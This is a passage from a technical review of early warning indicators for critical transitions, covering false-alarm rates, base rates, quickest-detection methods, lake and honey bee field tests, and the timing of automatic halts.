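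Ashwin and colleagues suggest that the Greenland ice sheet and the Atlantic circulation may be connected like this, because meltwater flow into the ocean would peak while the ice sheet was collapsing. A trigger meant to protect a fast downstream system should therefore monitor the upstream system too. Even there, in an idealised test with a steadily rising driver, prediction skill was good only shortly before the threshold and fell quickly at longer lead times.

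### The choice of measured variable

A system with many variables usually approaches a fold along only one combination of them. If X is the deviation along that critical combination and Y is an unrelated, stable fluctuation, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen write the measured variable as

Z = cos(θ)·X + sin(θ)·Y

The angle θ is the measurement's misalignment. At 0° the measurement records only the part that is losing stability, and at 90° it records none of that part. The variance of Z is cos²(θ) times the variance of X plus sin²(θ) times the variance of Y, and only the first term grows.

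Their formula also shows how much poor alignment delays the alarm. Suppose the alarm sounds when the variance is 50 percent above its starting value, and Y recovers at a rate of 1. If the measurement is perfectly aligned, the alarm sounds after the driver has covered 56 percent of the distance to the threshold. If the noise reaching the measurement through Y is as strong as the noise through X, the alarm sounds at 79 percent. If the noise through Y is ten times as strong, the alarm sounds at 99.98 percent, and a random fluctuation would probably have tipped the system first. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen conclude that the absence of a signal is not evidence that a system is far from a transition.

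A stable variable can also hide the trend if it recovers more slowly than the critical one. Ashwin and colleagues simulated a two-variable example starting 100 time units before the threshold. They found almost no trend in the slowest recovery rate until about 30 time units before the threshold, when the critical variable became the slower of the two.

Monitoring the wrong variable can also produce a false signal. Chekroun and Lucarini analysed two variables in which disturbances to one feed into the other before fading. As they strengthened this connection, the variance rose a thousandfold and the autocorrelation reached 0.9997, although the system's recovery rates had not changed. Measuring a suitable combination of the two variables removed the false signal. Finding that combination requires a model of the system or a record of several variables, so a monitoring programme that records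 only one variable cannot make this correction.

### Checks before relying on slowing

An operator can check most of these conditions before installing a trigger.

1. Work out from the mechanism whether a rising driver would weaken recovery. Some systems do the opposite. Titus and Watson (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, describe a population model in which variance and autocorrelation fall before the transition, because the range of conditions from which the population recovers gets narrower and its sides get steeper. If the system fluctuates chaotically by itself, slowing may not occur either. Evers, Borsboom and colleagues (2024), in *Early warning signals of complex critical transitions in deterministic dynamics*, list two kinds of chaotic collapse that it does not precede, although other changes in the fluctuations can sometimes give a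 warning.

2. Calculate how quickly the software could move the driver across its whole permitted range, using its top speed rather than its usual speed. If that takes less than several indicator windows, limit the speed or measure more often. More frequent measurement helps only up to a point, because the window still has to span many recovery times.

3. Compare ordinary fluctuations, and the largest plausible shock, with the distance to the dividing point. If either could cover that distance, the process needs a wider safety margin whatever the indicators show.

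4. List the other systems that affect the driver, and find out whether any of them could collapse.

5. Disturb the system slightly while it is known to be far from any threshold, and record which variables recover slowest. Repeat the test at a somewhat higher driver level to see whether the measured variable slows down. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend estimating recovery from such experiments because a change in the strength of the noise affects it less than it affects variance. If no safe test is possible, a simulation is the next best option, provided that it includes the variables the monitoring leaves out.

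## From indicator to alarm: cut-offs, false alarms and base rates

A trigger needs a cut-off, the indicator value at which an alarm sounds. Indicators fluctuate even in a safe system, so a low cut-off causes false alarms and a high one misses transitions.

Suppose the managers of the harvested stock compute the variance over the last 50 surveys. They want an alarm by the time c reaches 2, and none while c is still 1. The true variance at c = 2 is about 1.65 times its value at c = 1, but 50 correlated surveys estimate it only to within 25 to 30 percent. Assuming perfect surveys and a known starting variance, the choices are roughly these:

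| Alarm sounds when the variance is above | Chance of a false alarm at c = 1 | Chance of an alarm at c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| its starting value | 47% | 92% |
| 1.2 times its starting value | 20% | 82% |
| 1.5 times its starting value | 3% | 58% |
| twice its starting value | under 0.1% | 22% |

Plotting the last column against the middle one for every possible cut-off gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A worthless indicator produces a diagonal line, because it triggers an alarm as often in safe systems as in endangered ones. A good indicator's curve bends towards the corner where it catches every endangered system and triggers no false alarms. The area under the curve (AUC) is about 0.89 here.

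Changing the cut-off only moves the managers along the curve. To get a better curve, they need a better indicator or more data. The cut-off they should choose depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) point out in *Early warning signals* that many false alarms may be acceptable when a missed collapse does far more harm.

### Error rates in simulated records

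The table makes the indicator look better than it usually is, because the managers already know what a safe variance looks like. In most cases they have only one record and must judge whether a trend in it means anything. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, measured how often that judgement is wrong.

They started from three records: a simulated population in an increasingly toxic environment, a laboratory population of water fleas heading for a crash, and an Antarctic ice core covering the onset of a glaciation. They fitted two models to each record, one in which the system stays stable and one in which its recovery weakens steadily as it approaches a fold. They then simulated 500 artificial records from each fitted model, so they knew which ones were approaching a transition.

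They tested two ways of telling the groups apart. The first used Kendall's tau to measure the trend in variance, which was computed over a sliding window half as long as the record. The second fitted both models to each artificial record and compared how probable the data were under each.

| Records modelled on | Data points | Caught by variance trend, at 5% false alarms | Caught by model comparison, at 5% false alarms | False alarms from variance trend, at 90% caught | False alarms from model comparison, at 90% caught |
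|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5.0% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

An alarm that sounded at random in 5 percent of records would also catch 5 percent of the transitions, so for the water fleas and the ice core the variance trend was close to useless. Tau varied widely in both groups. In one stable simulation, autocorrelation rose with a tau of 0.7 by chance. Using a window half the length of the record probably contributes to this, since only two such windows fit without overlapping, and a smooth drift between two noisy estimates can look like a strong trend.

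The model comparison did much better in most cases, but it had the advantage that the artificial records came from the same two models it compares. A real system would fit neither exactly. Boettiger and Hastings describe their set-up as a best case for both methods. Even so, with either method, catching 90 percent of the transitions in the simulated population meant false alarms in about half of the safe records.

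A rule that halts a process whenever Kendall's tau is "significant at 5 percent" could have a false alarm rate far above 5 percent. The standard test assumes independent points, but values from overlapping windows are not independent. Boettiger and Hastings note that, with enough data, the test will find a significant trend whether or not there is a warning signal. Comparing the trend with trends in artificial records, as Dakos and colleagues did, is safer, provided that the artificial records behave like the real system when it is safe.

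### Alarms with other causes

The artificial safe records were completely stable, so every false alarm in them was due to chance. Real systems that are in no danger still change, and some of those changes raise the indicators.

The simplest case is a change in the noise. Variance depends on the strength of the disturbances as well as on the recovery rate. If the weather affecting the harvested stock becomes 28 percent more variable while c stays at 1, the stock's variance rises as much as it would if c doubled to 2. The change in weather does not affect autocorrelation, so an alarm that requires both indicators to rise would not go off.

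Requiring both autocorrelation and variance to rise doesn't prevent false alarms when bad years start to cluster. Suppose the disturbances at c = 1, previously independent, now have a correlation of 0.3 from one survey to the next. The stock's autocorrelation rises from 0.46 to about 0.67, which is higher than its normal value at c = 2, and its variance rises by about a third, even though the stock still recovers as fast as before. Proverbio and colleagues found strongly correlated temperature fluctuations throughout the honey bee hive record, which may help explain why an indicator based on the balance of slow and fast fluctuations performed no better than chance.

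Trends that analysts fail to remove also cause false alarms. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) simulated twelve common forms of growth and decay, none of which can produce a critical transition, and added two kinds of random noise to each. Standard deviation and autocorrelation both rose clearly in 11 of the 24 combinations. In the quadratic growth curve, for example, the value changes by about 0.1 within the last window, ten times the standard deviation of the noise. That slope alone roughly triples the measured standard deviation and raises the autocorrelation from about zero to nearly 0.9.

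Rescaling the data did not remove these false signals, but all three detrending methods that Jäger and Füllsack tried did. In the record of global surface temperature, both indicators also rose in the raw data, and the rise disappeared after detrending. Jäger and Füllsack recommend always detrending, although they did not test whether it also removes some genuine signals. Operators should fix their filter's settings before monitoring begins. Lehnertz (2024), in *Time-series-analysis-based detection of critical transitions*, warns that if analysts tune a method separately for each window, the resulting trend may only reflect the tuning.

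Changes in measurement can have similar effects. Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, generated pure noise and varied only how it was recorded. When measurements became more frequent over time and the gaps between them were interpolated, the variance rose and the autocorrelation fell. Averaging over a growing number of records had the opposite effect. In a third example, both indicators rose when the noise was combined with an upward trend and an instrument that registers only values above a certain level, as an ice core records melting only on sufficiently warm days. A software team that adds sensors or changes its logging halfway through a run could cause the same kind of false alarm.

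A single large event can also cause a false alarm. Rietkerk and colleagues examined 150 years of a climate simulation that included the Samalas eruption of 1257. Variance increased significantly across 24 percent of the Earth's surface, and autocorrelation across 20 percent, because the sudden cooling changed the statistics of the windows that contained it.

Recovery sometimes slows without an abrupt shift following. In a simple model of the Atlantic circulation, Rietkerk and colleagues slowly increased the flow of fresh water. The circulation collapsed abruptly when a feedback was strong, but changed smoothly and reversibly when it was weak. Variance, autocorrelation and an estimate of the recovery rate gave significant warnings in both cases. Whether the warnings under weak feedback count as false depends on what the trigger is for. The system had lost resilience, so a manager might want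 to know, but an automatic halt is harder to justify when people can reverse the change afterwards.

### Records chosen because they ended in collapse

Many tests of early warning signals start with a famous collapse and check whether an indicator rose before it. This can make a useless indicator look good. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings simulated systems under constant conditions, so that none was approaching a threshold. Some collapsed anyway because of random fluctuations, and in those runs the indicators tended to rise beforehand.

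The harvested stock shows why. When c stays at 2.5 and chance alone causes the collapse, the indicators have no overall trend. But the last stretch before a collapse contains the unusual run of bad years that took the stock down to the dividing point. The stock lingers there, far from its average, which raises variance and autocorrelation. Someone who collects only those last stretches will find a warning signal in most of them.

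Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, added that any unusually large deviation has this effect, even if the system recovers from it. If a trigger halts the process at every such deviation, most of the halts will be unnecessary.

The prosecutor's fallacy is named after a courtroom error in which a prosecutor shows that an innocent person would be unlikely to match the evidence, then concludes that a person who matches is unlikely to be innocent. The same mistake with early warnings is to show that most collapses follow a rising indicator, then conclude that most rising indicators lead to a collapse. Testing an indicator requires records of systems that did not collapse, preferably systems chosen before anyone knew the outcome.

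### How many alarms are true

The share of true alarms depends on how rare transitions are. Suppose 2 percent of monitoring periods precede a transition. An alarm catches 80 percent of them and also sounds in 10 percent of the other periods. In 1,000 periods the numbers are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition approaching | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No transition approaching | 98 | 882 | 980 |
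| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Of the 114 alarms, 16 are true, or 14 percent, so there are about six unnecessary halts for every justified one. For half of the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10 percent to about 1.6 percent with the detection rate unchanged. An alarm still raises the chance of a transition from 2 percent to 14 percent, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 0.5 percent. Someone might reasonably order extra measurements at 14 percent but hesitate to shut down a profitable process.

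The same alarm is much more likely to be true in a riskier system. If 10 percent of periods precede a transition, 47 percent of the alarms are true. If only 0.2 percent do, under 2 percent of the alarms are true. Operators of a new process will rarely know which rate applies to them.

A second indicator would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first indicator's errors. Requiring two alarms like this one to sound together would catch 64 percent of transitions with a false alarm rate of 1 percent, and 57 percent of the joint alarms would be true. Variance and autocorrelation calculated from the same data do not have independent errors, because clustered bad years and trends that have not been removed raise both. A measurement of something else, such as the age of the fish, would probably be a better second check.

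Rietkerk and colleagues propose that climate scientists make this calculation explicit by writing Bayes' rule in terms of odds. The odds that a transition is approaching after a signal equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the signal if a transition is approaching divided by its probability if none is. In the fishery example, multiplying odds of 2 to 98 by 80/10 gives 16 to 98.

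Rietkerk and colleagues give an example that uses the model of the Atlantic circulation and a Kendall's tau of 0.3, which would be significant at 5 percent in a comparison with random noise. In their simulations, that value was about five times as likely in the version of the model without a tipping point as in the version with one. If experts had thought a tipping point half as likely as a smooth change, the signal would lower the probability of a tipping point from 33 percent to 8.7 percent. The researchers chose the numbers arbitrarily, so the example is not evidence about the real Atlantic. But it shows that a statistically significant warning can be evidence against the transition it is meant to detect, when another explanation fits the data better than noise does.

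### Testing week after week

A trigger keeps testing for as long as the process runs. If each weekly test has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false halt in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵², or 41 percent. Daily tests with the same false alarm rate would raise that chance to 97 percent. To keep the yearly chance at 5 percent, the false alarm rate of each weekly test would have to be about 0.1 percent.

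These figures assume that each test uses new data. With a long sliding window, this week's indicator is nearly the same as last week's, so false alarms come in runs. If a typical run lasts five weeks, false alarms in 1 percent of weeks amount to about one run every ten years. For the same reason, requiring the indicator to stay above the cut-off for several tests in a row filters out fewer false alarms than it would if each test used new data.

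Monitoring many places or variables multiplies the tests again. Rietkerk and colleagues tested every location in a climate simulation at the 5 percent level. In a period of weak volcanic activity, the warning had to appear at more than 13 percent of locations to be distinguishable from chance. In the period with the large eruption, the required share was 30 percent. Neighbouring locations share the same weather, so false alarms spread over whole regions. Trying several windows, filters and indicators and reporting the one that gives a signal also raises the chance of a false alarm.

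### Quickest detection

The statistical theory of this kind of repeated testing is called quickest detection. The aim is to detect a real change as quickly as possible for a fixed average time to a false alarm. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, Lorden first solved a worst-case version of the problem in 1971.

The method needs two probability distributions, f for measurements in normal operation and g for measurements after the change. Each new measurement x gets a score, log(g(x)/f(x)), which is positive if the measurement is more typical of the changed system. The CUSUM procedure, short for cumulative sum, adds up these scores but never lets the total W fall below zero:

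Wₙ = max(Wₙ₋₁ + log(g(xₙ)/f(xₙ)), 0)

The alarm sounds when W reaches a threshold b. Because of the floor at zero, a long safe history can't build up a large negative total that would delay the alarm later. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure uses a similar running total:

Rₙ = (1 + Rₙ₋₁)·g(xₙ)/f(xₙ)

It adds up the evidence for every possible starting time of the change, whereas CUSUM uses only the most likely one.

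*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates CUSUM with a change too small to see in a plot of the data. After 500 measurements, the average shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation. With the alarm threshold b set to 2, the alarm sounds 60 measurements after the change. Setting b to 1 would make it sound sooner, but would also cause a false alarm at measurement 112.

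In normal operation W tends to fall, so it reaches b only after an unlikely run of measurements. The chance of such a run shrinks exponentially as b rises, and the average time to a false alarm, T, therefore grows roughly as exp(b). After a real change, W climbs by an average amount D per measurement and needs about b/D measurements to reach the threshold. Combining the two gives

detection delay ≈ log(T)/D

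D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different the two distributions are. Xie and colleagues report that, to a first approximation, no procedure can do better than this when measurements are independent and false alarms are very rare.

The logarithm helps a halting trigger, because making false alarms ten times rarer adds only a fixed number of measurements to the delay. That number depends on D. For a detector that uses only the fluctuations of the harvested stock, a sudden change from the behaviour at c = 1 to that at c = 2 gives a D of about 0.045 per survey, so each tenfold reduction in false alarms requires about 52 more surveys. For a change to the behaviour at c = 2.5, D is about 0.42 and each reduction requires between five and six more. Early in the approach, when there is most time to act, the change is small and reliable detection is slow. An annual fish survey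 would take half a century to supply 52 measurements. Software logs might supply them in a minute, although measurements much closer together than the recovery time add little information.

### Quickest detection in a lake

Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2014), in *A new approach for rapid detection of nearby thresholds*, brought quickest detection to ecosystem data by applying the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic to a rolling indicator, such as the standard deviation over a recent window, instead of to the raw measurements. The method had an early test in a lake experiment described in *Changes in ecosystem resilience detected in automated measures of ecosystem metabolism* (2013). Over four years, researchers slowly added predatory bass to a lake dominated by small plankton-eating fish, with a nearby lake that already had many bass as a reference. Automatic sensors monitored both lakes. For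 some variables, the first alarm came more than a year before the ecosystem shifted, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists find early warning indicators of major ecological change*.

A reference lake is useful because it has the same weather as the monitored lake. A stormy summer should therefore raise the standard deviation in both and leave the difference between them much the same. But a suitable reference can be hard to find, and the statistics are less reliable than the theory suggests.

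In a research notebook, Boettiger (2013) raised several objections to the method. The theory assumes a sudden jump from one fixed distribution to another, but a warning indicator is supposed to rise gradually. The lake analysis treated the rolling standard deviation as normally distributed with the same spread in both lakes, which Boettiger considered clearly wrong. The reference lake was also in the state towards which the other lake was moving. An indicator of lost resilience should compare a lake near its threshold with the same lake far from it, and fluctuations in a third, stable condition are of little use for this comparison. Boettiger acknowledged that the method had still detected the transitions in real and simulated data, and suspected that he might be missing something.

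The choice of threshold matters more for a halting trigger. In theory, the operator decides how often a false alarm is tolerable and calculates the threshold from that. According to Boettiger, the lake researchers instead tried a range of thresholds and chose one where small changes barely affected the result. That is a sensible check, but an operator can't use it to work out whether to expect a false halt every month or every ten years.

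Operators can estimate the false-alarm rate by running the complete detector, including its window and filter, on long records of safe operation and counting the alarms. If the records are too short, operators can use simulations that include clustered disturbances, changes in measurement and the occasional large shock. Simulations that leave these out will probably give a rate that is too low.

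## How the indicators have performed on real ecosystems

Ecologists have tested early warning indicators in experiments where they deliberately pushed lakes towards an abrupt change, and on monitoring records from ecosystems as they changed. The indicators did fairly well in the experiments but mostly did little better than guessing on the monitoring records.

### Experiments on whole lakes

The best-known success is the experiment with predatory bass in Peter Lake, Michigan. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) reports on its first three summers. The lake began with 39 adult bass and many small plankton-eating fish. The researchers added 12 bass in July 2008 and 30 more in the summer of 2009. By late August 2009, the bass had produced about 1,280 young. As these grew, they ate the small fish, and by August 2010 the small fish, plankton and algae were at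 levels similar to those in the reference lake.

The researchers measured chlorophyll, the pigment that shows how much algae the water contains, and computed each indicator from the previous 28 days of data. In July 2009, the recovery rate fell close to zero and the autocorrelation rose close to one. The variance was high for most of 2009 and early 2010. These signs appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing.

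That lead time is shorter than it sounds because it is measured back from the end of the change. The food web was already reorganizing by July 2009, and Carpenter and colleagues say the signals appeared while the transition was under way. Their experiment did not test whether anyone could still have reversed the transition at that point.

Later experiments used fertilizer to cause blooms of cyanobacteria, microbes that can make lake water toxic. Pace and Wilkinson describe adding nitrogen and phosphorus to Peter Lake, which is clear, and Tuesday Lake, which is stained brown, with Paul Lake as an unfertilized reference. Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues (2017), in *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes*, compared six such nutrient additions, each lasting one season in one lake, five of which led to blooms. Using quickest detection, they found that at least one indicator gave a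 warning before the algae peaked in all but one case, and larger blooms had more warnings. The warnings came 1 to 61 days before the bloom. In a related experiment, researchers stopped fertilizing when the alarms sounded and the algae soon declined, according to the University of Virginia.

One season without a bloom provides very little evidence about false alarms. In *Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics*, Buelo, Pace and colleagues (2022) noted that earlier field tests had concentrated on lakes already known to be heading for a bloom. They fertilized a lake again and combined the results with data from past experiments, including seasons without added nutrients. They found that alarms from the rolling standard deviation were 2.5 to 8.3 times as frequent when a lake was being pushed towards a bloom as when it was not, depending on the variable measured.

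That range can serve as the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule. If 10 percent of monitoring periods precede a bloom, an alarm raises the probability of a bloom from 10 percent to between 22 and 48 percent. Alarms are therefore useful, but even at the top of the range about half of them would be false.

Autocorrelation did much worse. It produced fewer alarms, and they were no more frequent before blooms than at other times for any variable. This fits the theory poorly, because slower recovery should raise both indicators. The standard deviation could have risen only because the amount of algae varies more when there is more of it. That explanation fits the bass experiment less well, because the standard deviation there also rose relative to the mean.

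Spatial indicators also gave little or no warning. They varied so much between sampling dates that their values in the fertilized lake often resembled those in the reference lake. The evidence on spatial indicators is mixed, however, because *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation* (2017) reported spatial signals before a bloom in an earlier experiment that used a similar mobile sensor platform.

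### Surveys of monitoring data

Burthe, Henrys and colleagues (2016), in *Do early warning indicators consistently predict nonlinear change in long-term ecological data?*, examined 126 abundance records for 55 kinds of marine and freshwater organisms. They looked for turning points in abundance and for significant increases in variance or autocorrelation, then checked whether the two occurred together.

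| Outcome | Variance | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| Warning and turning point | 9% | 13% |
| Turning point without a warning | 38% | 40% |
| Warning without a turning point | 53% | 47% |

Only about 15 percent of the variance warnings and 22 percent of the autocorrelation warnings were true, and most turning points came without a warning. These percentages leave out periods with neither a warning nor a turning point.

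A turning point in one population is not necessarily a critical transition. In *Early warning indicators in aquatic ecosystems*, a commentary on the survey, Allen and Birge question whether the changes were lasting shifts of the whole system and whether the measured variables were closely tied to how the system works. If many of the changes were not critical transitions, the missing warnings are weak evidence against the theory. The false alarms are still a problem for anyone who has to decide whether to act on a warning.

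In *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems* (2016), Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues tried to avoid this objection by choosing five lakes whose shifts ecologists understood well. They tested four indicators on 16 records that ended in an abrupt change. Autocorrelation and the spectral ratio each moved in the expected direction in ten records, the standard deviation in nine and skewness in seven.

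At least one of the four indicators moved in the expected direction in 14 of the 16 records. Tossing a coin for each indicator would produce this result in 15 records on average. A single indicator would move in the expected direction in ten or more of the 16 records about 23 percent of the time by chance. Autocorrelation and standard deviation rose together in five records, about as often as they would if they were unrelated.

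Gsell and colleagues also compared the trends with those in artificial records with no approaching transition, and repeated the comparison for many window lengths. Of the 64 trends, only three were significant for more than half of the window lengths, and 32 were never significant. In Lake Veluwe, one of the five ecosystems, none of the four indicators changed as expected before the water cleared in 1995.

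Gsell and colleagues had no comparable lakes without a transition, but O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) included them in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*. They analysed plankton records from nine lakes and first identified which abrupt changes looked like critical transitions. A change qualified only if the amount of plankton jumped both over time and in response to a small change in conditions such as temperature and nutrients. The amount also had to cluster around two levels, with signs of hysteresis. Only four of the 18 combinations of lake and plankton type passed, two for plant plankton and two for animal plankton, each in a different lake.

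The researchers then tested the indicators on 44 series from the groups that had a critical transition and 242 from those that did not. They cut the transition series off before the change. The probabilities of a correct classification were as follows:

| Method | Monthly data | Yearly data |
|---|---|---|
| Several series combined, expanding window | 59% | 71% |
| One series, expanding window | 57% | 67% |
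| One series, sliding window | about 50% | 29% |
| EWSNet, a neural network | about 41% | about 41% |

An expanding window keeps all the data collected so far. In this test, it raised an alarm when an indicator stayed more than two standard deviations above its past average, whereas the sliding window used Kendall's tau. Even for the best method, the 95 percent range was 38 to 77 percent in monthly data and 47 to 87 percent in yearly data, so it may have been no better than guessing. These results also somewhat overstate performance, because O'Brien and colleagues chose the detrending methods that worked best on the lakes with transitions.

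One version of EWSNet detected 92 percent of the approaching transitions in monthly data, but it also raised an alarm in 80 percent of the series with no approaching transition, so its alarms were only 1.15 times as likely before a transition as otherwise. A version trained on rescaled data raised false alarms in 23 percent of the safe series but detected only 12 percent of transitions. EWSNet's developers recommend adapting the network to each lake, but O'Brien and colleagues did not, because they wanted to know whether it worked without adaptation. They suggest that the first version could still have merit where missing a transition does more harm than intervening needlessly. However, using it as a halting trigger would also stop most safe processes.

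A fixed cut-off also outperformed Kendall's tau in *Ecosystem metabolism as an early warning indicator of lake algal blooms* (Tassone, Foster and colleagues, 2026), which compared the two on data from eight US lakes. The cut-off detected more blooms, gave longer lead times and caused fewer false alarms. Indicators based on lake metabolism, meaning the production and use of oxygen and organic matter, detected 86 percent of the blooms, but directly measured variables, especially water temperature and chlorophyll, gave better warnings.

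### Honey bee hives

In November 2026, Proverbio and colleagues tested the indicators on honey bee colonies, first in mathematical models and then in real hives. In the models, the driver is the death rate of foragers, the bees that leave the hive to collect food. The simplest model tracks only the numbers of hive bees and foragers. Two extended versions add food supplies or extra deaths among young bees.

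In all three models, the colony shrinks steadily as the death rate rises and reaches zero at the threshold, which is a transcritical bifurcation. The harvested stock, by contrast, is still fairly large when it reaches its threshold and collapses. Like the stock, the colony recovers more slowly as it nears its threshold, so its variance and autocorrelation should rise, but its falling size is a simpler warning.

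The researchers used the simplest model to simulate the colony at a series of rising death rates and tested whether the indicators rose with them. When samples were no more than about 100 days apart, the trends became significant once each record was about 1,600 days long, or more than four years. With one-year records, they found no lasting significant trend, however often they sampled. Real colonies infested with the parasitic mite *Varroa destructor* can collapse within one or two years.

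The field data came from ten hives in northern Italy in 2018. Five had mite infestations that the beekeepers left untreated, and four of these colonies collapsed. The other five received treatment and survived. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes from August to November. Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the infested hives, but also in colonies that survived, and the AUC scores were low:

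| Indicator | Daily averages | 20-minute readings |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Daily minimum | not tested | 0.48 |
| Slope of the frequency spectrum | not tested | 0.50 |

A falling mean temperature did slightly better than the indicators of slowing recovery. With only ten hives, none of these differences is reliable. Infestation and collapse also nearly coincided, and the two groups stood 4 kilometres apart, so an indicator that distinguished them might have detected mites or a difference between the sites.

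The timing of the alarms is more discouraging than the AUC scores. Proverbio and colleagues used the mean-temperature cut-off that best balanced missed collapses against false alarms, and counted an alarm only if the signal lasted at least five days. With the 20-minute readings, the alarm sounded in all ten hives. With daily averages, it sounded in all six colonies that survived and in only two of the four that collapsed. Some alarms came weeks before the hive temperature changed abruptly. The researchers suggest that even an unreliable warning a month ahead might help a beekeeper, but an alarm that sounds in every hive doesn't help them choose which ones to treat.

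Part of the problem was that hive temperature did not reliably track colony size. Bees keep the hive near 35 °C in summer, and in some hives the temperature held steady while the colony shrank. In others, it fell while the number of bees stayed the same or grew. The temperature changed abruptly around mid-October in most hives, including those that survived. Some sharp changes in the indicators also coincided with work on the sensors at the end of September.

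### Why the experiments do better

Carpenter and colleagues wrote that the bass experiment created ideal conditions for detecting a warning. They changed the lake slowly compared with how fast the plankton responded, measured it often, and had used a model of the lake to work out what to expect.

The reference lake probably helped most with false alarms, and the surveys had no equivalent. The hive study included healthy colonies, but the researchers calculated the indicators for each hive separately, without subtracting the changes that all the hives shared. They used the healthy colonies afterwards to count false alarms.

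Sampling rate matters too, although it is hard to say how much. Sensors in the lake experiments took readings every few minutes, while Gsell and colleagues had fortnightly or monthly data on algae that reproduce within days. They found no relation between the sampling interval and the indicators' failures, but fortnightly and monthly data are too similar for a strong test. Van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer show in *No warning for slow transitions* that record length also matters, and the hive records covered only one season.

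Researchers running an experiment also know that a driver is rising, because they are raising it. In monitoring data, several drivers may change at once, and some may change suddenly. Mites, food shortages or bad weather could have raised the bees' death rate too quickly for the indicators to follow.

The surveys may also contain few critical transitions to detect. The plankton groups that O'Brien and colleagues counted as having a critical transition included one in Lake Kinneret and one in Lake Washington, where ecologists had already reported abrupt shifts. But an abrupt change in Lake Mendota, where a shift had also been reported, did not meet their criteria. An analysis of 24,452 US lakes found that climate affected the amount of algae in 34 percent of them, but only 13 percent of those, or about 4 percent of the total, had the potential for a lasting shift between states. Most of the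 abrupt changes were temporary.

Classifying old records is also uncertain. O'Brien and colleagues call their classification a best guess, because hysteresis is visible only if the driver later falls. Some of the shifts they rejected may have been critical transitions whose driver never fell far enough to show hysteresis.

The hive study suggests that frequent data and a known cause of stress are not enough. The hives had both, but the researchers had only a few months of data and had to use temperature as a stand-in for colony size. An automated process could offer better conditions if its logs record the variable that would collapse and the operator controls the cause of stress. A second copy of the process, run at a safe setting under the same outside conditions, could serve as the reference.

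### Ranking resilience instead of forecasting dates

Defenders of the indicators say that critics wrongly expect them to predict shifts. A 2017 article in Resource, Wageningen University's magazine, which also covered Gsell's results, quoted Scheffer as saying that a shift "can never be predicted" because chance also plays a part. Scheffer argued that researchers can still measure whether a system is losing vitality, and so they now prefer the term "indicators of resilience". Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes also recommend reading the indicators as probabilistic assessments of changing resilience.

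The argument from chance is sound, as the harvested stock held at c = 2.5 showed. There is also some evidence that the indicators can rank systems. Wilkinson and colleagues found that the indicators correctly ordered the fertilized lakes by resilience and tracked changes within each lake.

However, this interpretation makes the indicators harder to test, because if every alarm without a collapse counts as a true sign of low resilience, no alarm can be counted as false. Researchers would have to measure resilience another way, for example by disturbing the system slightly and timing its recovery. In Gsell's lakes, 17 of the trends in the expected direction were already present when the researchers cut the records to three years. These trends could reflect years of real fragility or an unrelated drift, and researchers cannot tell which from the records alone.

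Proverbio and colleagues rejected the resilience interpretation for their hives as not very useful, since every colony becomes more fragile as winter approaches. O'Brien and colleagues favour measuring resilience, but with other tools, such as methods that estimate a community's stability from how its species affect one another and don't assume that a threshold exists.

A ranking by resilience could help a manager who has ten lakes and money to protect two. An operator of several automated processes could use one to decide which to inspect first. An automatic halt also needs a cut-off, because the least resilient process in a group may still be safe.

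## Lead time against stopping time

A correct alarm can still come too late, because a halt takes time to order and carry out. The system may also keep deteriorating after the pressure on it has fallen.

### Adding up the delays

Suppose a team has decided in advance how far it will cut the driver when the alarm sounds. Let W be the time from when the true value of the indicator passes the cut-off until the system has deteriorated too far for that cut to save it. The halt works only if

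W > detection delay + decision time + wind-down time + momentum

Detection delay is the time until the alarm sounds. Decision time runs from the alarm to the order to halt, and wind-down time runs from the order until the driver has fallen. Momentum is how long the system keeps deteriorating after the driver has fallen. The stopping time is the decision time plus the wind-down time. The lead time is W minus both the detection delay and the momentum.

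In this example with invented numbers, a program sets weekly quotas for a coastal fleet and keeps raising them. W is 60 weeks.

| Part | Cause | Weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | The indicator's window has to fill with recent surveys | 26 |
| Decision time | Scientists check the alarm and a committee meets | 6 |
| Wind-down time | Boats finish their trips and permits already sold run out | 10 |
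| Momentum | Few young fish are growing up, so the stock keeps shrinking | 8 |
| Total | | 50 |

The lead time is 26 weeks and the stopping time is 16, which leaves a margin of 10 weeks. An automatic halt would remove the six weeks of decision time and raise the margin to 16 weeks. But if the program raised quotas fast enough to halve W to 30 weeks, even the automatic halt would come 14 weeks too late. To halt in time, the team would have to bring the detection delay below 12 weeks by using a shorter, noisier window.

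### Fast and slow levers

Biggs, Carpenter and Brock (2009), in *Turning back from the brink*, asked whether indicators give managers enough warning to prevent a transition. They modelled a lake in which large fish eat small fish, small fish eat the young of the large fish, and either kind can dominate. People can cause the small fish to dominate by catching the large ones, or by clearing trees when they build houses on the shore. Those trees would otherwise fall into the water and shelter the young of the large fish.

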